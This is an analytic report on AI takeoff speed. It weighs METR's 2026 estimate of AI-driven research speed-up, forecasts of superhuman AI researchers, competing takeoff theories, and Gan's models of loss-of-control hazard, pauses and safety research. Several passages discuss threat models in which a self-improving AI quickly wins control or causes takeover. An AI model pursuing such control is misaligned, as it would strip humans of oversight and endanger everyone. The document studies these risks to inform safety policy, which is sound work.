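OpenAI had asked its researchers almost the same question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model. Tadepalli converts these answers into an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 10–12% faster. The comparison understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but that can't easily explain the difference between 1.3 and 12. Tadepalli expects the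 true speed-up to be somewhat higher than the survey implies.

Tadepalli also suggests faster growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments as a possible cause. METR ruled out training compute, but not this experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimates that if experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have become 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. If that effect and a 12% gain from AI multiply, the combined speedup is about 1.4 times, which matches METR's estimate for all developers and lies within its plausible range.

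The evidence is consistent with AI having sped up research by a little or a lot. METR saw evidence that Tadepalli did not, which is a reason to give METR's 80% figure some weight. But the reports of the largest uplift come from the weakest method, a poll answered with emojis.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led some forecasters to expect a SAR much sooner. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all now expected a SAR in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

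Their main reason was that AI had already made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. It also put the world five months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*. They then forecast the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
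| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

Four of the five results fall in 2027, but much of the data comes from one company, so the agreement between the results is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 1.7 figure is too high, several of the results are too early. The forecasters said they wrote the post quickly and might have made errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

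Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, reached a similar view. He gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if development doesn't slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also put the risk of an AI takeover within that year closer to 10% than 1%.

Others had doubted that recursive self-improvement was near, including the novelist and futurist Naam (2026), who argued the case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR finished its work. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's result surprised so many people, since employees of AI companies had been warning for some time that the inside information was alarming.

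Tadepalli accepts that research at Anthropic has sped up, but doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027. METR studied progress toward AI that can do AI research. To go from there to AI that outperforms experts in practically every field, companies may need data from those fields, which could be slow to collect. He notes that people who expect powerful AI to take decades usually base their view on this later step, and METR's assessment provides no evidence about it.

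Davidson (2026) takes a position between these two in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks METR's results are strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. For an explosion to happen with fixed computing power, better AI has to supply more research labour, more labour has to lead to more effective research, and more research has to produce better AI.

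Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than he did before, and the other two slightly stronger. The acceleration is evidence against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It does not test the milder view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power would limit progress to several times today's pace.

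Even if AI did not cause the speed-up, research may be more productive than people thought, which would strengthen the third link. The remaining explanation, which Tadepalli suspects is right, is that some other input, such as hiring or experimental compute, grew unusually fast, in which case the speed-up would not strengthen that link. Davidson concludes that "It could still go either way".

### What each theory got right

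The speed-up before full automation is the clearest success for Christiano's account. As he predicted in 2021, it began with coding assistants that gradually improved. He was also right that general AI systems would earn large and fast-growing revenues. His prediction that weak AI would transform the wider economy has not come true so far, and his own forecast now leaves little time for it to do so.

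Yudkowsky expected an ordinary economy and laboratory systems well ahead of anything on sale, and both descriptions fit late 2026. The claim that AI's impact goes from negligible to overwhelming in one short step fits worst. In Bostrom's formula, if AI makes research go 1.7 times as fast, it supplies about 41% of the total effort. If METR's 1.7 is right, Anthropic is not far short of the crossover, and AI's share reached that level without a jump from nothing. If Tadepalli's 1.1 is right, the share is only 9%, and most of the rise is still to come.

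In the nuclear pile analogy, those shares correspond to multiplication factors of 0.41 and 0.09. Both are well below the threshold of 1, so we can't conclude from either that a chain reaction will start, but the first rules out an approach to the threshold without any visible signs.

Byrnes expected language models to help researchers about as much as Google and programming libraries do. METR's estimate suggests considerably more help, although OpenAI's survey is closer to what he expected. His narrower claim, that language models assist smart people more than they replace them, is still consistent with METR's observation that AI can't do the most important research by itself. He could also point out that none of these measures tests whether a language model can keep inventing useful new concepts without people correcting it.

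Hanson's doubt that one project will get far ahead has some support. Google DeepMind's newest Gemini models have scored very well on benchmarks, and Tadepalli can't see how the company caught up if its two rivals' better internal models gave them a decisive advantage in research. Those rivals may still have better unreleased models, so this is evidence about public products more than about the companies' internal progress.

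Jones's weak links explain how large gains in software research can leave output almost unchanged. But his two scenarios showed that a model with explosive growth later on also predicts almost no change in output for these years. The AI Futures Model includes partial automation, so it makes predictions about this earlier period, but it predicted far less acceleration by November than METR found.

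### Gradual research, sudden economy

Suppose Christiano's one-in-three chance comes true, and superintelligence arrives in November 2027. World output has grown by about 3% a year until then. That is only about 13% over the four preceding years, so whether this passes his four-year doubling test for a slow takeoff depends on how long the superintelligence takes to produce the first one-year doubling, and on how fast the economy grows in the meantime:

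| Time from superintelligence to the start of the first one-year doubling | Average yearly growth needed in that time for a slow takeoff |
|---|---|
| None | Impossible |
| 1 year | 83% |
| 2 years | 37% |
| 3 years | 25% |
| 4 years | 19% |

If the economy takes off at once, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though weaker AI had visibly sped up research at a leading company for more than a year and AI's abilities may have followed a smooth curve throughout. This outcome would match Yudkowsky's account of the economy before takeoff and Christiano's account of how AI progressed.

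This outcome is compatible with Christiano's argument that slightly worse AI comes first, but not with the assumption that people have time to put it to use. If a much better AI replaces each generation within a few months, firms are still rearranging their work around the old system when the new one arrives. AI companies are the exception because they can use a new system as soon as they have trained it. Partial automation then speeds up research while other firms are still adapting.

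A slow takeoff is still possible by this test if superintelligence has to build factories, robots and power stations before output can rise much. Davidson guessed that unlimited AGI could raise output about sixfold without any new equipment, which is enough for a one-year doubling if firms adopt it quickly. But Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that automating all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth, so a doubling would have to wait for machines that do physical work. If output grew 25% a year for three years while superintelligence built those machines, the takeoff would count as slow.

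But a takeoff of that kind would be slow for a reason Christiano did not give in 2018. Almost all of the four-year doubling would come after superintelligence, and AI below the threshold would have changed the economy very little. Growth figures would give governments no warning before the most dangerous systems existed, which is Kokotajlo's objection to using output as the measure. Governments would have to watch the AI companies instead, and in November 2026 one of those companies had redacted the most informative evidence about itself.

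## What would a complete theory of takeoff have to include?

Gradual and sudden accounts of takeoff can both be right if they describe successive periods of one history. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of research notes, records Eric Drexler's argument that a fast takeoff would probably begin in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". Drexler finds it extremely implausible that high-level AI would arrive before weaker AI that an ingenious, well-funded group could use to gain a decisive advantage. He thinks people who expect otherwise have either ignored how AI developed or failed to imagine what others could do with AI of intermediate ability. Growth statistics can't test this claim because, as Kokotajlo noted, AI can become dangerous before it adds much to world output.

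The notes consider a similar scenario, in which progress looks like an ordinary slow takeoff until AI has general intelligence somewhat below the human level, then crosses a threshold and a fast takeoff begins. They propose discussing the "shape prior to takeoff" (business as usual or upheaval) separately from the speed of the takeoff, and suggest that Yudkowsky probably wrote only about the speed and so never contradicted Christiano. That goes too far, since Yudkowsky forecast in 2021 that growth would stay near 5% until the end. But separating the two helps in interpreting the evidence from 2026, most of which concerns the shape.

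A late jump would remove some of the advantages people expect from a slow takeoff. Issawiki goes through the ones Christiano listed. People would still see clearly beforehand that AI was going to transform the world, and policymakers would still have time to respond. But early safety experiments might be of little use, because the AI that comes after the jump could be too different for the same methods to work. Rivals might also have nothing close to the leader's AI.

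### What carries over from the earlier period

According to Issawiki, even Christiano would expect a self-improving AI to win control quickly if someone dropped it into today's world without warning. Christiano's more hopeful account depends on that AI arriving later, when rivals have systems that are almost as good and can fight back. The same AI can therefore have very different effects depending on what people have built by the time it appears.

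Computing power is the easiest part of this inheritance to count. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for a large surplus of hardware beyond what current AI can use. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* points out that an overhang doesn't cause a jump by itself, since developers may use it up gradually as their systems improve, but it makes any jump larger. If a new algorithm produces an AI that needs 1,000 chips, a company with 10,000 chips can run 10 copies at once, and a company with 10 million can run 10,000.

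Research speed matters in the same way, because a faster start brings the singularity in Ord's equation closer.

The effect of rivals depends on more than the size of the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on the economics of pausing AI, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Those ideas run out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to close the same six-month gap.

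Defences and public attention depend on what people did with the weaker AI. Weaker AI can help repair software and watch for attacks, but a repair helps only if someone makes it before the jump. Visible progress may alert governments, while years of harmless use may persuade people that the warnings were exaggerated.

### Is a month worth more during takeoff?

Safety knowledge also carries over, and people disagree about when it is easiest to acquire. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's strategy, which neither of its authors fully accepts. It argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, for three reasons:

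- Safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems instead of guessing about them.
- Governments usually regulate in response to something that has already happened.
- People learn to use a technology, and to resist its harms, by living with it.

If this is right, it can make sense to accept an earlier takeoff in exchange for a longer one. A leading company might even reduce the danger by using up spare computing power now, leaving less for a later jump.

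One reader objected that companies can speed up takeoff but can't simply choose a slow one, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another estimated that a pause gives people six extra months now but three fewer months later, because chips keep improving during the pause while algorithms don't. The pause is then worthwhile unless a later month is worth more than twice as much as a present one. A third reader guessed that a later month is worth ten times as much for alignment research. The post's argument also relied on coordination being easy because the leading labs were few and all Western. That reasoning is weaker now that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at only four to eight months.

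The value of the later months also depends on whether people can keep up. A participant in the discussion of *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* distinguished how fast AI advances in calendar time from how fast it advances relative to human understanding. If people can learn from AI's explanations, study its internals and use it in their own research, a change that would overwhelm people today might be manageable for those living through it. The participant saw no strong reason to expect this, because an AGI's thoughts would be very alien and each new way of thinking would help it find the next.

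Safety researchers can get more done each month and still fall further behind. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research three times as fast, each month will produce three months' worth of safety work at the old pace, but ten months' worth of new capabilities to make safe.

### Seven requirements

A reader of Raemon's post suggested that a good description of takeoff should give AI's capabilities at each point on the curve. A complete theory would also have to explain what produces those capabilities and how they affect the world. This report draws each of the seven requirements below from a gap in an existing theory, and no single author has proposed them all.

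1. A threshold with an observable test. Yudkowsky put the start of an intelligence explosion anywhere between a better compiler and a sped-up von Neumann, so nobody could say whether AI had reached it. Sarma and colleagues suggest events that people could recognize, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or automating more than half of AI research. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, recommends that companies track the pace of software progress, test whether AI can do hard research tasks alone, and measure how much it speeds up their staff. He suggests randomized trials as well as surveys for the last of these, which seems wise given that employees' answers in 2026 implied anything from 1.3 to 12 times.

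2. A path from inputs to capability. Christiano explains why usefulness should improve gradually, but he gives no rule for how much better AI becomes with a given number of chips and researchers. His argument therefore can't predict whether the period before the threshold lasts two years or 20.

3. The effect of partial automation on research. The standard equation starts when AI does all the research. Every measurement so far comes from research that AI does only in part, so the equation has no prediction to compare with them.

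4. A separate path from capability to impact, with room for delays and jumps. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* mostly treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity, and its authors give an example of what can go wrong. Suppose ten times as much computing power raises a language model's accuracy on some test from 99% to 99.9%, exactly on trend. The smaller model can plan a day ahead and write news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company. Capability has followed its trend, but usefulness has jumped.

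5. The responses of investors, rivals and governments. In Gan's model, a monthly limit on risk makes the leading country's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world as a whole. The limit slows the leader late in takeoff, which lets an unrestrained follower draw level when AI is most dangerous. A theory without rivals would count the rule as a success.

6. The state of the world at the threshold. Theories of the later period need starting values for computing power, research speed, the number of capable rivals, defences and safety knowledge. Theories of the earlier period rarely calculate more than one or two of these.

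7. Predictions for each stage that could turn out wrong. Christiano complained that fast takeoff allowed anything to happen until the end. Sarma and colleagues want people outside the AI companies to attack the assumptions of influential takeoff models, vary their inputs and compare their predictions with events, as scientists do with climate models.

None of the five best-known accounts meets all seven:

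| Requirement | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Davidson | Ord | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable threshold | No | Yes, but only afterward | Partly; the share of tasks AI could do is hard to measure | No | Yes, in choices a company would make |
| Inputs to capability | In words | No | Yes | Yes, after full automation | Yes |
| Partly automated research | No | In words | Yes | In words | Yes |
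| Capability to impact | In words; regulation holds impact back | In words; assumes people use AI promptly | Yes, but the model has no delays | No | In written scenarios, not in its model |
| Responses | Governments and developers, in words | Investors, in words | Investors | No | Rivals and governments, in separate proposals |
| World at the threshold | An ordinary economy | An economy already growing very fast | Output, computing power and research speed | Assumed | Computing power and research speed |
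| Predictions that could fail | A few | Yes, for revenue and growth | Yes, for most stages | Few | Yes, for AI research |

Davidson's account covers the most. It starts when AI can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks and continues past full automation. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* notes that he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. His account is weakest on the delay between AI being able to do a task and people using it for that task. The AI Futures Project has more precise milestones, but its model follows AI research and leaves out the economy. Ord's account leaves out the most because he set out to analyze the mathematics of an explosion, which needs few of these parts.

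### A map of the disagreements

Two other projects cover subjects that most of these accounts leave out. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes one part of a large model of the AI risk debate. In the model's diagram, each disputed claim is a node, and arrows show which answers make others more or less likely. This part has four outputs: whether an intelligence explosion happens, whether AI capabilities jump near human level without AI improving itself, how fast the economy grows afterward, and whether many projects or only a few have the most capable AI.

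These outputs let people state a position precisely. A skeptic, for example, expects no explosion and no jump. They expect the economy to take years or longer to double and capable AI to be held by many groups. Of the four positions compared, only Yudkowsky's has a few projects holding nearly all the capability.

In the model, the chance of a jump depends first on whether hardware or software will be the last thing developers need. If it is hardware, the chance depends on whether AI with almost enough computing power would be almost as capable. If it is software, the chance depends on how many breakthroughs remain and whether the last one is a "missing gear" that makes everything else work. The authors think emulating a human brain on a computer is probably such a case, since 99% of an emulation presumably wouldn't have anything like 99% of a brain's abilities.

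They otherwise assume the remaining breakthroughs are all about the same size. If five remain, the last one covers a fifth of the remaining distance to human-level AI. If 50 remain, it covers a fiftieth, and the AI just before it is already nearly as useful as human-level AI. But they haven't settled how to define a breakthrough, so this part of the map does more to show what people would need to learn than to help them learn it.

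The map also connects takeoff speed to rivalry. Copying is often easier than inventing, which helps projects that are behind. But a faster takeoff probably speeds up the leading project more than the others, and it gives the leader more reason to keep its discoveries secret. Takeoff speed can therefore affect who has powerful AI, though in the model an explosion doesn't automatically lead to concentration.

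All four outputs describe what happens around human level or later. The years before that appear mainly as evidence about whether a jump is coming. The paper also says that the model needs more detail on slow politics and regulation, and that it omits explosions in which hardware and software progress can keep accelerating only together. For example, better AI might design better chips, which might then help it design better AI. The map is useful for finding the source of a disagreement, but not for forecasting what will happen in a given year.

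### Adding safety knowledge and danger

Gan, an economist, built a narrower model that tracks the danger month by month. As Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes it, the model starts at the Automated Coder and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI company divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard is the chance each month of permanently losing control of AI, given that it hasn't happened yet:

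hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

State hazard is the danger of having AI of a certain capability in the world, and it adds up over time. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger AI whose properties nobody yet knows, so it depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. Adding about 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves both hazards at every later level of capability.

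A slower takeoff spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state hazard but also gives safety researchers more time before each step.

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the capability range, which AI passes through in the last three months.

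The model starts S at zero at the Automated Coder, so it leaves out how much safety knowledge people gain beforehand. This matters because, with Gan's numbers, eight more months of safety research at the usual rate would halve the hazard throughout takeoff and cut the risk from 75% to 50%.

We can use the same numbers to test whether later time is worth more. Suppose the company pauses capability research for a year, continues its usual safety research, and then follows the original path a year late. If it pauses at the start of takeoff, the risk falls to 40%. If it waits until AI is halfway up the scale, the risk falls only to 67%, because the company has already faced a quarter of the total hazard and has to spend the year alongside a more dangerous AI. Safety research would have to be about four times as productive during the later pause for the two to be equally good. So time during takeoff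 is worth more only if safety research becomes much more productive, and having better systems to study may not be enough to achieve that.

Gan also considers a plan in which the company first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows the full-speed path. Since its computing power quadruples in a year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and can put the rest into safety. One version of this plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, and customers get 13% less value from AI over five years than they otherwise would. That result assumes safety research is just productive enough for the company to stay under a monthly risk limit while reaching every milestone no more than a year late, and nobody has measured whether it is.

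Growing computing power makes waiting harder when there are two countries. In Gan's paper on agreements, both countries stop improving their best AI but keep adding chips, so either could break the agreement and advance faster than before. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and less than six after two years. In the main example, an agreement that both sides would keep voluntarily lasts just under 19 months. Matched safety research extends this to about 25 months. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause.

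### The case against completeness

Gan's model also shows a drawback of adding parts to a theory. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict government limits on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would produce this figure, so the match is not evidence for the model. If the guess had been 60%, the same procedure would have given a productivity less than half as high, and the model would still have matched. Gan says that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

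A theory with many adjustable numbers can fit almost any observation. If AI research speeds up while the economy doesn't, its defenders can assume a longer delay in adoption. If investment falls short, they can assume more cautious investors. Either change may be correct, but a theory that permits both after the fact is as hard to refute as one that predicts nothing about the period before the threshold.

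The more numbers a theory fixes in advance, the less likely they are all to be right. If a theory makes seven independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven are true is only 48%. A detailed account of takeoff can seem more convincing than a vague one while being less likely to be true.

A partial theory avoids much of this and can be right about the part it covers. Ord's proof about the length of rounds holds whatever happens to world output, and adding a revenue forecast would introduce guesses without improving the proof.

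But governments have to act in both periods, so somebody has to connect the partial theories. It would help to keep the parts separate enough that one can be wrong without the others being wrong too. For example, METR's estimate of the research speed-up was far higher than the AI Futures Model had predicted. That result is evidence against the model's account of how quickly AI improves research, but not against its definition of an Automated Coder, and it doesn't show how long other industries will take to use one.
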